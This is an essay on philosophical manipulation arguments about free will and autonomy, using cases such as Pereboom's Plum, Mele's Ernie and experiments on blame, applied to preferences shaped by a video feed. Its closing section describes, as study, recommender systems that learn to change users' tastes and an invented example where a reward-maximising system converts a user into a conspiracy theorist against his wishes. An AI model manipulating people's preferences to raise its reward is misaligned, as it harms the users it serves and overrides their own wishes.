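2. Neuroscientists created Plum and programmed him to reason selfishly much of the time, but they can't control him directly.
3. Plum's family and community trained him strictly to be selfish, when he was too young to prevent it.
4. Plum grew up normally in a deterministic world and turned out selfish.

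Pereboom holds almost everything else fixed. In each case, Plum is equally selfish and kills White for the same reasons. He wants to be moved by his desire to kill her, so he meets Frankfurt's condition. He would have decided differently in some situations where his reasons were different, so his reasoning is responsive to reasons in Fischer and Ravizza's sense. He can understand moral reasons and often acts on them when he has little to gain from ignoring them. He acts in character, and the desire is not irresistible. Matheson notes that Pereboom's conditions do not include historical ones, but argues that Plum meets those too, even under the neuroscientists' direct control.

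Pereboom expects readers to agree that Plum is not responsible when neuroscientists control him directly. He then argues that no difference between neighbouring cases could make Plum responsible in one but not the other, so Plum isn't responsible in the ordinary case either.

One objection is that other people manipulate Plum in the first three cases but not in the last. In reply, Pereboom replaces the neuroscientists with a machine that formed spontaneously, without a designer. He thinks Plum would still not be responsible, and that a rule excusing only people manipulated by other people or machines would be ad hoc. In his view, the best explanation of why Plum isn't responsible in any of the cases is that factors beyond his control causally determine his decision. Matheson argues that Pereboom doesn't need this explanation, since the conclusion already follows if the cases don't differ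 in any relevant way.

Several critics have objected that someone whose every state comes from a radio-like device is hardly an agent. Pereboom, in *Responses to John Martin Fischer and Dana Nelkin*, therefore uses a milder form of direct control. The neuroscientists press a button just before Plum starts to reason about White, which makes him more selfish. They induce exactly 15 "egoistic strength units", which they have calculated is just enough to guarantee that he will decide to kill her. If Plum had just received an unexpectedly large pay rise, it would have taken 16, and he would have spared her. Pereboom compares the button to a bad smell or disappointing news, which can make people behave worse without stopping them from being agents.

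The milder version preserves Plum's agency but also resembles everyday life more closely, so readers may be less sure that he isn't responsible. Fischer, in *Review of Free Will, Agency, and Meaning in Life, by Derk Pereboom*, says that if the urge is strong but not overwhelming, Plum may be responsible but much less blameworthy than usual.

In *Direct Manipulation Undermines Intentional Agency (Not Just Free Agency)*, Buckareff (2025) argues that even the button prevents Plum from acting intentionally. He uses Christopher Peacocke's example of a neurophysiologist who reads a person's intentions from their brain and decides to produce the matching movements. The person moves just as they intended, but whether the movements happen is up to the neurophysiologist. Buckareff thinks direct manipulation has the same structure, because the causal chain leading to Plum's decision passes through someone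 else's intention. If he is right, we can't use the button case to draw conclusions about ordinary agents, who do act intentionally. But he limits the objection to direct manipulation, so an incompatibilist could start from the programming case instead.

### Ernie and the goddess

Mele's zygote case, which Fischer quotes in full in *The Zygote Argument remixed*, removes direct control altogether. Diana, a goddess in a deterministic universe, wants a certain event to happen in thirty years. She knows the laws of nature and the present state of the universe, so she can work out which zygote would grow into somebody who will bring the event about. She creates that zygote in a woman, and it becomes Ernie. Thirty years later, Ernie considers what to do, judges that a certain action is best, and performs it, as Diana planned.

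Ernie is mentally healthy, has excellent self-control, and is well informed about everything that concerns him. Nobody has coerced him into any relevant attitude, and no value he can't shed plays any part in his action. He therefore meets a version of the conditions that Mele proposed as sufficient for acting freely if compatibilism is true. Yet many people think he isn't free, because a goddess settled what he would do before he was born. They also find it hard to see any important difference between his zygote and others in a deterministic universe. Mele does not endorse the resulting argument, because he is undecided whether Ernie is free.

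Ernie's case is harder for historical theories than Beth's. Diana did not bypass Ernie's capacity to assess his values, because he had no such capacity as a zygote. Once he developed it, nobody interfered with it. De Marco and Cyr point out that theories based on bypassing can't distinguish him from anyone else in a deterministic world.

A positive historical condition doesn't help, because Ernie can have whatever kind of childhood it requires. Diana only has to choose a zygote and a universe in which Ernie takes responsibility in the way Fischer and Ravizza require.

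Christman's test would disqualify some of Ernie's values if he felt alienated from them when he learned about Diana. But he might be pleased, as religious people may be pleased to think that God made them for a purpose. And someone nobody designed could be just as upset to learn that events before their birth had determined what they would value.

The same problem arises for preferences. Suppose Diana designed Ines so that Ines would one day want a smallholding. Ines still spends a winter considering it, and what she learns affects what she wants just as it would have without Diana. We find nothing wrong if we look only at how her preference formed that winter. A historical theorist can accept that the preference is her own, or can add a condition about who made her and why. The second option makes the theory depend on events long before she had any preferences.

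### Accepting that manipulated people are responsible

McKenna distinguishes two kinds of reply to manipulation arguments. Hard-line replies reject the no-freedom premise and hold that the manipulated person can be free and responsible. Soft-line replies reject the no-difference premise and hold that the manipulation differs from ordinary determinism in a way that matters. A philosopher may take a hard line on one case and a soft line on another.

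McKenna gives a hard-line reply to the four-case argument by going through the cases in reverse. He starts with the case in which Plum has a normal upbringing in a deterministic world. An open-minded person has no decisive reason to deny that this Plum is responsible, so they should be undecided. But if the cases don't differ in any relevant way, as Pereboom claims, that person should also be undecided about Plum when neuroscientists control him. The argument then lacks the premise it starts from, a firm verdict that the controlled Plum is not responsible.

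Fischer uses the same strategy against the zygote argument. Suppose Mary and her partner John conceive Ernie by accident, despite using contraception. Nobody would think that the accident affects whether he is responsible for what he does at thirty. It also makes no difference if they wanted a child, or even if they chose the moment of conception because they believed it would lead him to perform a particular action. Fischer sees no reason why replacing the couple with Diana should matter. He also imagines a fertility clinic where a robot implants the zygote after a random draw, and then supposes that Diana implants the same zygote instead. Ernie's life is exactly the same in both cases.

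Fischer calls the result a dialectical stalemate. People who start with Diana's case conclude that Ernie isn't responsible, while people who start with John and Mary's conclude that he is, and the argument gives no reason to prefer either starting point.

Pereboom answers that we have no right to favour our intuitions about ordinary cases. Most people begin by assuming that wrongdoers deserve blame, and he thinks they fail to fully consider what determinism implies. In ordinary life the deterministic causes of our actions are usually hidden, and his stories draw attention to them. He therefore hopes to persuade people who have not yet taken a side. But he concedes that the argument can't force anyone to agree, and that compatibilists whose intuitions differ from his are not irrational.

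Pereboom's answer explains why someone undecided might start with the neuroscientist case, but it doesn't show that they must. His stories draw attention to causes, but also to people who want a murder to happen, and ordinary determinism involves no such people. Neither side helps the historical theorist, because McKenna's reply accepts Pereboom's claim that the differences between Plum's pasts don't matter.

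Hard-liners also try to explain why manipulated people seem not to be responsible. One suggestion is that we blame the manipulator and wrongly infer that the victim is blameless. De Marco and Cyr test this with a case that has no manipulator. Natalie is as kind as Mele's Sally was before psychologists gave Sally a murderer's values. While Natalie sleeps, an electromagnetic storm changes her values in much the same way. She wakes up, thinks it over and kills her neighbour. If Natalie seems not to be responsible, blame for a manipulator can't be the reason. McKenna suggests instead that our intuitions developed alongside everyday practices and are unreliable in such strange situations. He points out that we still hold real people responsible after radical changes they neither foresaw nor controlled, such as those some new parents and religious converts report.

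According to De Marco and Cyr, Fischer suggested in 2017 that our intuitions about manipulated people are really about their autonomy, which he thinks responsibility does not require. This lets a compatibilist hold that Beth is responsible and still explain why something seems wrong. His suggestion would also support historical theories of autonomy, since Beth would lack autonomy because of her past.

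However, an incompatibilist could restate the argument in terms of autonomy. If Ernie is not autonomous, and ordinary people in a deterministic world do not differ from him in any relevant way, then they are not autonomous either. Fischer's suggestion defends responsibility against the original argument, but a theorist of autonomy still has to reply to this version.

### Looking for a relevant difference

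In his review of Pereboom's book, Fischer defends a soft-line reply to the four cases. He is inclined to think that Plum is responsible in the programming case but not when neuroscientists intervene directly. His reason is that responsibility requires people to act from a mechanism that is their own. When the neuroscientists intervene, they replace Plum's practical reasoning with a process for which he has never taken responsibility. But if they only program him at the start, he grows up and takes responsibility for how he reasons. Fischer thinks this initial design is no worse than an ordinary start in life, since everyone begins with dispositions they didn't choose. He admits that he finds these questions very unclear and that his published replies have probably been inconsistent.

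Pereboom replies that Plum's reasoning is as much his own after the button is pressed as before. If someone behaves badly after hearing that their team has lost, we don't say that the bad news replaced their practical reasoning. If it did, nearly every passing influence would too, and people would hardly ever act from a mechanism of their own.

One difference is that the neuroscientists chose the dose to get White killed, whereas nobody arranged the match to make a fan behave badly. But Fischer can't use this to separate the button from the programming, because the neuroscientists also intended the murder when they programmed Plum. He would do better to rely on stronger direct control, such as the moment-to-moment version, although with that much control Plum may not be an agent at all.

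Fischer's distinction is also a limited guide to preferences. Karl was an adult with settled ways of thinking when the feed began to influence him, so his case does not involve initial design. But the feed showed him things and left him to react, which is more like hearing about a lost match than having neuroscientists alter his brain.

Other soft-line replies focus on the manipulator. According to Buckareff, several philosophers argue that Ernie differs from ordinary people because he is carrying out Diana's plan. This explains why Ernie seems unfree, which theories based on bypassing can't do. But this view can't excuse Natalie, as a bypassing theory can, because nobody planned what she did. *On the manipulator-focused response to manipulation cases* treats natural forces like those in Natalie's case as the typical problem for these views, and adds several new cases to test them. A theorist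 could combine both conditions, but would then need to explain why two such different conditions each remove responsibility.

McKenna warns that whenever a soft-line reply names a condition that a manipulated person fails to meet, an incompatibilist can probably invent a new case in which the person meets it. If the condition is that the victim responds to reasons, the manipulator can make the victim do so. If the condition is that nobody has bypassed the victim's judgement, the manipulator can finish before the victim has any. McKenna concludes that compatibilists will eventually have to take a hard line.

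The warning is a good reason not to expect too much from adding conditions, but it doesn't prove that every soft-line reply fails. A reply fails only if the new case meets the added condition and still convinces us that the person is not responsible. Ernie meets far more conditions than Sally, but the verdict on him is less secure. Mele is confident that Sally is not responsible for killing her neighbour but undecided about Ernie. A compatibilist with a historical theory can therefore take a soft line on Sally and a hard line on Ernie. *Initial Design, Manipulation, and Moral Responsibility* (2021), a critical notice of Mele's *Manipulated Agents*, takes a position close to this. It defends a positive historical condition on responsibility and argues that compatibilists can both meet the zygote argument's challenge and explain why the argument is tempting.

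### Is determinism really the problem?

We can also test Pereboom's explanation by removing determinism from the cases. De Marco and Cyr adapt a story of Mele's about Paru, who is as kind as Sally and undergoes the same brainwashing. Her universe is not deterministic, and until the moment she decides, she could choose to kill her neighbour Peter, choose to kill his twin, or fall unconscious. She chooses to kill Peter. Many people will think Paru isn't responsible, although nothing determined her choice.

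Stephen Kearns raises a related dilemma. If manipulation takes away responsibility, then manipulated people differ from ordinary people in a deterministic world, and the no-difference premise is false. If it doesn't, incompatibilists should be able to describe cases of determinism without manipulation in which people seem just as clearly not responsible. Kearns offers such cases and finds that they don't produce the same intuition. Pereboom and Patrick Todd have replied to him, and an incompatibilist can say that manipulation merely makes the effects of determinism easier to notice. But this reply doesn't explain the case of Paru, whose choice was not determined.

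Paru's case therefore gives historical theorists some support, because she and Sally have the same kind of past, and that past seems to excuse them both whether or not determinism is true. It is much harder to construct a similar case without determinism for Ernie. De Marco and Cyr know of only one detailed case of initial design without determinism, and they think it is hard to describe one in which the person meets the usual incompatibilist conditions for freedom but still seems not to be responsible. So the brainwashing of adults is better evidence that history matters than Diana's design of Ernie is. If Ernie is unfree, the reason may well be determinism, which would affect everybody in his universe.

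### What follows for preferences

If manipulation arguments succeed and determinism is true, Ines's preference for a farm is no freer than Karl's, because events before her birth settled how her winter of reflection would end. Pereboom would reach the same conclusion if determinism were false, because he thinks the most plausible kinds of indeterminism also don't give people the control that basic desert requires. So if Ines's preference meets a criterion and Karl's fails it, that criterion can't be a test for the kind of freedom these arguments are about.

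Someone who wants such a criterion can assume compatibilism. Determinism alone then does not prevent an attitude from being a person's own, so they can look for faults in the particular process that produced it. But they must also say whether the preference is her own in the version of Ines whom Diana designed. If it is, somebody can plan another person's wishes decades in advance without making those wishes any less autonomous. Many compatibilists will accept this about a goddess and a zygote but be less comfortable about parents or companies with similar powers.

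Todd argues that incompatibilists need only the weaker premise that Ernie is less blameworthy than he would otherwise be. Justin Capes and Hannah Tierney reply that compatibilists can accept that determinism reduces responsibility, as long as it doesn't remove it. A similar reply may work for autonomy. If determinism makes everyone's preferences slightly less autonomous, it affects Ines and Karl alike, and the one-sided feed could still make Karl's preference less autonomous than hers.

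The alternative is to use a weaker notion of autonomy than the freedom these arguments target. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that people who reject basic desert can still accept other kinds of responsibility. One is attributability, which Pugh thinks is the only kind autonomy requires. People may also be answerable for what they do, meaning that others can ask them to justify it. Pereboom defends this practice because it helps protect people from harm, repair relationships and improve character, none of which requires anyone to deserve blame. Autonomy could similarly depend on whether an attitude expresses a person's own judgement, even if nobody deserves praise or blame for having it.

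Philosophers who think that autonomy requires moral responsibility, as Fischer and Knutzen do, can't take this route so easily. Fischer, in *What Moral Responsibility is Not*, holds that autonomy requires people to identify more robustly with the sources of their actions than responsibility does. In his chapter for O'Connor and Sandis, he describes what autonomy adds as listening to one's own voice, or being guided internally. If autonomy includes both basic desert and internal guidance, a successful manipulation argument rules it out for everyone. But internal guidance doesn't obviously depend on desert, so someone persuaded by Pereboom could reject basic desert and still call internal guidance autonomy.

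This weaker notion doesn't by itself distinguish Karl from Ines. Both can say why they want a farm, and Karl's wish is attributable to him because it reflects who he is now. To count it as less his own, we would have to show that months of selected videos left his judgement with less influence over his wish than Ines's judgement had over hers.

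## Can causal models tell manipulation from ordinary causation?

We can compare two causes of the same event by asking how easily each could have failed to cause it. In 2017, Oisín Deery and Eddy Nahmias used this idea to argue that manipulated people differ from people whose actions are merely determined. Tierney and Glick set out this account in detail and then criticise it in *Desperately Seeking Sourcehood*.

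### Danny and Manny

Deery and Nahmias compare two imaginary thieves, Danny and Manny, and want to explain how Danny can be responsible for his theft even if Manny isn't. Danny lives in a deterministic universe. Thirty years after his parents conceived him, he finds a wallet on a deserted street with $500 and the owner's ID in it. He sees reasons to return the money and reasons to keep it, thinks for a while, and keeps it. Manny lives exactly the same life, but the goddess Diana assembled his zygote so that he would steal the money, much as she did with Mele's Ernie.

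They rely on the interventionist theory of causation, on which one variable causes another if an intervention on the first would change the second. If we set Danny's decision to returning the wallet, he doesn't steal the money, so his decision is a cause of the theft. Manny's decision is a cause of his theft for the same reason, but so is Diana's. Deery and Nahmias then ask which cause has the strongest link to the theft, and call it the causal source. One link is stronger than another if it does better on two conditions, which Tierney and Glick call reliability and stability:

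- Reliability: with background conditions held fixed, the link predicts the effect across a wider range of interventions on the cause.
- Stability: the link predicts the effect across a wider range of changes in the background conditions.

For example, the length of a spring predicts how hard it pulls back, but the prediction has limited reliability because it fails once somebody stretches the spring too far. It also has limited stability if the spring works in summer but snaps in a frost.

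Diana and Manny do equally well on reliability, so the comparison depends on stability. Torek, in *How Manipulation Arguments Mischaracterize Determinism*, retells the main example. Suppose each man's sister phones with exciting news just before he would have noticed the wallet. The call distracts Danny, and he walks past it. But Diana would have foreseen the call and arranged for Manny to turn off his phone earlier. She would also have planned for bad weather or a passing police officer. When we assess the link between Manny's own decision and the theft, we have to leave out her planning. Without it, a police officer could stop Manny as easily as one could stop Danny. Diana's decision therefore predicts the theft across more circumstances than Manny's does, which makes her the causal source.

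Nothing in Danny's past plays the same role. If determinism is true, the state of the universe before his birth led to the theft in the circumstances that actually arose, but it wouldn't necessarily have done so if his sister had phoned. Danny's own decision is therefore the causal source of the theft. Deery and Nahmias hold that people can be fully free and responsible only if the causal source of their action lies in their own psychology, so they reject the no-difference premise.

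Deery and Nahmias's reply depends on a manipulator who would adjust the plan. If a mindless machine had happened to assemble Manny's zygote in the same way, it would not have prepared for the phone call, and Deery and Nahmias accept that Manny could then be responsible. Tierney and Glick point out that Pereboom and Mele have both described cases with machines or force fields instead of manipulators, so it is unclear whether this account does better than other soft-line replies. Like other replies that focus on the manipulator, this one can't excuse Natalie, whose values changed in a storm.

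### The boss and the assassin

Tierney and Glick's main objection is that reliability and stability can favour different causes. A mafia boss hires an assassin to kill an enemy, and she decides to poison the enemy's dinner on a Thursday evening. Her decision is the more reliable cause, because she could have chosen another method or day and those decisions would also have predicted the murder, whereas the boss could decide little more than whether to hire someone and whom. But the boss's decision is the more stable cause. An assassin who killed for fun might have stayed at home because of rain or a cold. With the boss paying her, she would probably go anyway, and if she failed, he could hire someone else.

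Deery and Nahmias don't specify how to weigh the conditions, so their account doesn't settle who is the causal source of the murder. If a source must do best on both conditions, this murder has no source, and neither the boss nor the assassin is responsible. That is hard to believe, especially since each would have been responsible acting alone.

Suppose instead that doing best on one condition is enough to count as a source. The boss and the assassin then both count, which seems right. But Manny does as well as Diana on reliability, so he also counts as a source of his theft, and the difference between him and Danny disappears.

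Giving priority to reliability would make only the assassin responsible, because she had more ways of bringing about the murder. Tierney and Glick find it puzzling that the number of ways should decide who is to blame. Giving priority to stability suits the case of Diana better, but it makes only the boss responsible, and it gives strange results for accidents. They describe a culpably distracted driver who crashes at a pothole. He would not have crashed if he had been paying attention or if the pothole had not been there. The pothole might lead to a crash under a wider range of conditions than his distraction does, which would make it the causal source and excuse him. Considering only what people do doesn't solve the problem. If a truck was also involved, its momentum might make its driver's behaviour the most stable cause, even though she was alert and drove safely.

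Deery and Nahmias also suggest treating responsibility as a matter of degree. If someone walks past a person in need, and the noise of a lawnmower explains this better than the passerby's own psychology does, the passerby may be less responsible for not helping. By the same reasoning, a pothole could make a distracted driver less responsible for crashing. Tierney and Glick reject this because distracted drivers often crash into things, and the existence of those things is no excuse.

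If sourcehood comes in degrees, both the boss and the assassin can be sources. But Manny's decision is linked to his theft exactly as strongly as Danny's decision is to his, so they are equally responsible. Diana's stronger link doesn't weaken Manny's. Her link would reduce his share if the degrees had to add up to one, but then any additional cause, however weak, would make a person less responsible. Tierney and Glick cite experiments in which people did not divide responsibility this way.

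Tierney and Glick consider a final reply, that the boss's order is part of the assassin's reasons, so her decision is at least as stable as his. On that view, she does best on both conditions and the boss is not responsible at all. They also think it is circular, or at least uninformative, to use a theory of free will to decide what each variable includes when the model is meant to be used to determine who acted freely.

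These objections are convincing against causal sourcehood as a general condition on responsibility. A defender could compare only people who aim at the outcome, which would exclude the pothole and the careful truck driver. But the boss aims at the murder, so the account would still wrongly give the assassin an excuse. Tierney and Glick think the account is better at identifying what to change to get a different result. Filling in the pothole may be the best way to prevent future crashes, even if the driver is to blame for this one.

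### Reaching a goal despite obstacles

Usher (2018), in *Agency, Teleological Control and Robust Causation*, relies on stability alone, which he calls robustness. He explains the idea with a comparison from William James. Iron filings drawn towards a magnet just press against a card placed in their way, whereas Romeo climbs over a wall that separates him from Juliet. Usher calls this ability to reach a goal despite obstacles teleological control.

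Usher suggests measuring robustness by the fraction of similar circumstances in which the effect would still occur, and thinks that robustness determines how responsible people are. Someone who shoots a victim in the heart would have killed him in most similar circumstances. Someone who wants a man dead, but only lets him escape through a jungle where one person in ten dies, leaves the result largely to chance, so Usher judges this person less responsible if the man dies. But a sniper who kills a victim from a distance at which nine shots in ten miss seems as guilty of murder as someone who fires at close range, which counts against Usher's view.

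On Usher's view, we trace an action back through its robust causes as far as we can, and whoever is the earliest robust source is responsible, provided that they can reason practically and were pursuing their long-term interests. Usher thinks that firm intentions are attractors, states that a system approaches from many starting points, as a marble rolls to the bottom of a bowl from anywhere on its side. At other times, called bifurcations, a tiny difference can send the system in a quite different direction, as when a marble is balanced on a ridge. Bifurcations include difficult decisions and turning points in forming a character. We can usually trace an action back only so far because no event before a bifurcation robustly explains what comes after it.

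Usher applies this to Pereboom's four cases. In the ordinary case, Plum became selfish because of many genetic and social influences, and slightly different ones might have made him kinder, so the robust causes begin with Plum. When neuroscientists directly control his reasoning, they can respond to any change that threatens their plan, so the robust causes begin with them and he is less responsible. Strict training falls in between, depending on how effective it is. In general, Usher measures a person's responsibility by subtracting others' control over the person's goals from the person's control over the result. Pereboom is then right that the cases differ only by degree, but the degree affects how responsible Plum is.

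Usher doesn't think Diana reduces Manny's responsibility, because she chose the zygote based on the actual state of the universe. If we suppose that it rains on the day of the theft, she can no longer do anything to make sure he steals the money. Tierney and Glick reply that we should imagine a universe in which it was always going to rain that day. Diana would have foreseen this and adjusted her plan slightly.

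This disagreement depends on what we count as the cause. The particular arrangement of atoms that Diana made is a fragile cause of the theft, because it might not have led to it if it had rained. Her decision to use whatever arrangement would work is a robust cause. The verdict on Manny depends on which of them we put in the model, and the theory of causation does not determine that choice.

### Steering someone through their own reasoning

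Causal sourcehood and robustness both measure how firmly an outside agent steers the result, not whether the person's reasoning was engaged. The graph of how farm videos affect a preference shows this if we add a variable (D) for the result that somebody else has decided to bring about. An arrow runs from D to the material (M), which affects the preference (P) both directly and through reflection (R). Stability concerns how dependably D leads to P, whether or not the influence passes through R.

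Suppose a teacher is determined to make Ines understand compound interest before she borrows money for her farm. The teacher repeats any lesson Ines misses and finds another example if one doesn't help. The teacher's decision therefore predicts what Ines will believe across a very wide range of circumstances, but Ines believes it because she has followed the calculation. Natalie's storm is the opposite case. It changed her values without engaging her judgement, but it did not steer her towards any particular result.

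Usher suggests telling good education from indoctrination by whether people end up with different values. Good education encourages them to consider several viewpoints, so their values vary, whereas indoctrination makes their values alike. This test may work for political or religious opinions, but nearly everybody who learns arithmetic well reaches the same answers, and we also hope that nearly every child learns that cruelty is wrong. Uniform results show that the influence was strong, but not that it bypassed anyone's judgement.

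If Karl had lingered on sailing clips, his feed would have shown him more of them, and by summer he might have wanted a boat. So the feed steered him firmly towards watching more videos, but not towards wanting a farm.

Now suppose someone who wants to sell land controls the feed and will keep adjusting it until Karl wants a farm. By chance, the seller never needs to adjust it, and Karl sees exactly the same videos in the same order. On Deery and Nahmias's account, the seller may now be the causal source of whatever Karl does to get a farm, although nothing about Karl or his winter is different. This makes the account historical in an unusual way, because the two cases differ in what someone else would have done if Karl had reacted differently.

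The seller's readiness to adjust the feed could matter a great deal to whether Karl is subject to another person's will, as Pugh's captain is when somebody seizes the ship's helm. But as long as the seller never acts on it, it is irrelevant to whether Karl's own judgement formed his wish. *On the manipulator-focused response to manipulation cases* treats views based on bypassing as the main rival to views that focus on the manipulator, and the two Karls suggest why it is hard to replace one kind with the other.

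### Could anyone plan a life in advance?

Deery and Nahmias compare Diana with the weaker causes in Danny's distant past. Torek argues that the distant past, described in enough detail to imply the theft, is not a cause of it at all. Tiny differences in the state of the world can have large effects later, as they do in the weather, so only a complete microscopic description of a large part of the universe thirty years ago would imply that Danny steals the money. At that level, according to the best deterministic theories in physics, the present implies the past just as the past implies the present. Causation runs only from cause to effect, so Torek concludes that this two-way relation is not causation.

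It follows that if Danny had decided differently, the microscopic past would have been different too, but Diana's plan would have been the same. If one motive had not led Manny to steal, she could have used another. Torek thinks only something that would be there whatever we did can take away our control. We assume the whole past is fixed in this way because the large-scale events we remember are.

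Torek illustrates this with Alice, who leaves for work at eight o'clock and stirs up a slight breeze. Two weeks later, a snowflake blows off an Antarctic ice shelf. If she had left a second later, a different snowflake would have blown off. The state of the ice shelf, together with the laws of nature and the rest of the world, therefore implies when she left, but nobody would conclude that she had no control over when to leave. Torek thinks the microscopic past gives no better reason to conclude that she lacked control.

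An incompatibilist can accept the physics and still doubt that Danny's decision was up to him. Torek says that Alice has no control over the snowflake because she doesn't know how it depends on what she does. By the same reasoning, Danny has no control over the microscopic past, even if it would have been different had he returned the wallet. Torek does give a good reason to think that the past doesn't constrain Danny's decision the way Diana constrains Manny's.

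Torek also considers a Diana who is part of the physical universe. She would need to know the microscopic state of everything within thirty light-years that could affect Ernie, and to gather this information faster than light. Torek argues that even if the laws of nature allowed this, either she would lack the knowledge and control of a real manipulator, or her mind and Ernie's would exchange so much information that he would be part of her rather than a separate victim.

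In *Why the Manipulation Argument Fails*, Deery and Nahmias also appeal to the speed of light. They imagine someone who sets up 5,000 dominoes that will take 500 seconds to fall and then switch on a New Year sign. Just as this person topples the first one, a solar flare leaves the sun. Its radiation reaches Earth 500 seconds later and disables the switch. No one on Earth could have known about the flare before then, because no signal can travel faster than light.

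Diana has the same problem over thirty years. Aliens thirty light-years away might send a message that arrives just before the theft, so Manny might stay home to watch the news and not find the wallet. Even in a deterministic universe, therefore, nobody subject to our laws of nature could guarantee what he will do. Deery and Nahmias conclude that the manipulation argument does not show that determinism would rule out freedom for people like us.

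They consider several ways to rescue the argument. Diana might only hope that the zygote will become a thief, and she might get lucky. But then she has no more control over the theft than an ordinary early cause does, and readers have less reason to think Manny is unfree. She might exist outside the universe and know everything about it, but then the argument requires a supernatural being as well as determinism. Or she might watch Manny's life and step in whenever he departs from her plan. The speed-of-light limit doesn't rule this out, but determinism alone doesn't imply that anyone is ready to correct us.

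Many philosophers will reply that an impossible goddess can still help us see what determinism involves. Deery and Nahmias think that anyone who uses her this way must explain why she illustrates the threat from determinism instead of adding a different one. Whoever is right about this, their argument also has a consequence for preferences. Real parents and companies can't settle decades in advance what somebody will want, so to steer a person firmly over a long period, they have to keep observing the person and correcting their course.

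### Why do people excuse manipulated agents?

Several psychologists and philosophers have tested whether most people accept the no-freedom premise about manipulated agents, and what their judgements depend on. The manipulator's intention might matter in itself, as Deery and Nahmias's account suggests. Or people might assume that manipulation has damaged the victim's ability to deliberate or made the victim act against deeper values.

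Sripada (2011), in *What Makes a Manipulated Agent Unfree?*, asked 240 people to read about Bill, who sees Mrs White jogging in a park. He hates her, thinks carefully about his own desires and values, and kills her. Afterwards he wholeheartedly endorses what he did. Half of the participants read that a scientist, Dr Z, had taken Bill from an orphanage as a baby and secretly raised him to want her dead. The other half read that Dr Z had intended to do so, but another family adopted Bill, who came to hate Mrs White by chance. Of those who read the second version, 91% agreed that Bill killed her of his own free will, compared with 36% of those who read the first.

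Participants also said whether they agreed with statements about Bill's mind. Three concerned corrupted information, such as whether his upbringing had kept him ignorant of non-violent ways to act. Three concerned his "deep self", such as whether the killing failed to reflect who he truly was. In the indoctrination version, participants agreed with the corrupted-information statements 63% of the time on average, and with the deep-self statements 38% of the time. Using a statistical model, Sripada estimated that these two factors together accounted for 82% of the difference in judgements about free will. Once he took them into account, the indoctrination itself had no further significant effect.

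In a second study, 120 people read the indoctrination story with an extra paragraph explaining that Bill had learned about right and wrong, knew the truth about Mrs White, and had core values that permitted killing her. Sripada concludes from the two studies that people judge Bill unfree because they think his psychological capacities are damaged, not because he lacks ultimate control over who he is. He also thinks the results make extra historical conditions unnecessary, because ordinary conditions on a person's psychology already account for the judgements.

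The evidence for this last claim is weaker than it looks. Two of the three statements about Bill's deep self mention Dr Z: that Bill killed only because Dr Z wanted him to, and that Dr Z constrained him to act differently from how he wanted to deep down. People may have agreed with these because they thought Dr Z was in control, not because they noticed a conflict in Bill's values. The statements about corrupted information also partly concern Bill's past, including whether he had been deprived of any opportunity to learn the truth. So the statements don't clearly separate Bill's present mind from his history.

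The statistical model can't establish the direction of influence either. Sripada assigned people to one story or the other, but he only measured their beliefs about Bill's mind, so some participants may have first decided that Bill was not free and then looked for something wrong with him. In *Outsourcing the Deep Self*, Björnsson mentions critics who argue that Sripada's use of this kind of model is flawed, and others who argue that his theory of the deep self makes the wrong predictions.

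Phillips and Shaw, in *Manipulating morality*, tested more directly whether the manipulator's intention affects blame. In their first study, 78 people read about a government whose actions cause a severe food shortage. Hungry industrial workers then raid a village, steal food and kill innocent people. In one version, the government planned all this to start a secret war, while in the other it destroyed the food by accident. The workers don't know about the plan, so they face the same situation in both versions. But participants blamed them less when the government had planned the attack, with an average rating of 4.35 compared with 5.32 when the shortage was accidental.

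A second study, with 334 people, compared two cases that differed much less. In both, the government caused the shortage to get workers to attack a particular village. Participants gave the workers an average blame rating of 3.89 if they attacked that village and 4.27 if they attacked a different one. The government received about equal blame in both cases. The effect is modest, but it closely matches Deery and Nahmias's account, because the government steered the workers towards only one of the villages.

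Phillips and Shaw then asked 123 people whether the government had made the workers attack. Average agreement that it had was 5.02 when the government had planned the attack and 3.98 when it had not. This difference in how people judged causation helped to explain why they blamed the workers less. It also did so in further studies with 189 and 405 people, which included three new stories. In these studies, Phillips and Shaw also tested whether participants blamed the workers less just because they blamed the government more, and found no good evidence for this. A final study with 300 people ruled out the explanation that participants imagined the workers in a more desperate situation when somebody had planned it.

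Deery and Nahmias support their view with these experiments and a series by Dylan Murray and Tania Lombrozo. Murray and Lombrozo first confirmed that people hold manipulated agents less responsible, then ran six more experiments to find which features of manipulation matter. People's judgements of responsibility fell most when the manipulation bypassed the victim's mental states. Murray and Lombrozo explain this by how one person's intentions can affect whether an outcome still depends on someone else. Bypassing and firm control may therefore be related in ordinary judgement, even though the example of Ines's teacher shows that one can occur without the other.

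People seem to excuse manipulated agents for more than one reason. In the story about the workers, a manipulator's intention reduced blame even though nobody tampered with the workers' deliberation or values. But participants still blamed the workers considerably, and in the other experiments blame fell most when there were signs that something had gone wrong in the victim's mind. The evidence is least secure for a mismatch with deeper values, because of how Sripada worded the statements.

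Such experiments can test claims about what people find intuitive, and philosophers on both sides make such claims. If most people excused Bill only because they imagined that he was ignorant or at odds with himself, their verdict would not support an argument about someone who was neither. But the experiments can't show whether the verdict is correct. The same ratings are consistent with a hard-liner's view that participants were wrong to blame the workers less because of a plan the workers knew nothing about, and with a historical theorist's view that participants noticed something important about the workers' relation to the government.

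Judgements about blame are also an imperfect guide to autonomy. To learn what people think about preferences, researchers could describe the two versions of Karl, one with an ordinary feed and one whose feed belongs to the land seller, keeping the videos and his reactions the same. Nobody in either version would have done anything that needs an excuse. The researchers could then ask whether Karl's wish for a farm is his own.

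## How do path-specific objectives treat changes in human preferences?

The people who built Karl's feed may never have meant to make him want a farm. But if they trained it to get clicks, it could have learned to change his tastes, because some tastes make clicks easier to predict. Videos are easier to choose for somebody with one strong interest than for somebody who likes a bit of everything. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey et al., 2021) suggests that a recommender might also get more clicks from posts that stir up strong emotions, since emotional users may be more predictable.

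*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives an invented example in which a system is rewarded for changing a person's preferences. The system can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Bob dislikes such material, so showing it to him the first time earns a reward of −100. But it also turns him into a conspiracy theorist, so each later time earns 100. If training adds up the rewards over three or more steps, the best policy is always to convert him, even though he initially wanted the system never to do so.

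### When does a system gain by changing someone?

Everitt and colleagues analyse such cases with causal influence diagrams, which are causal graphs that mark one variable as the system's decision and at least one other as its reward. In their recommender example, the decision (D) is which posts to show, and the reward (U) is the number of clicks. The posts affect clicks directly (D → U) and also affect the user's later opinions (O), which affect clicks (D → O → U).

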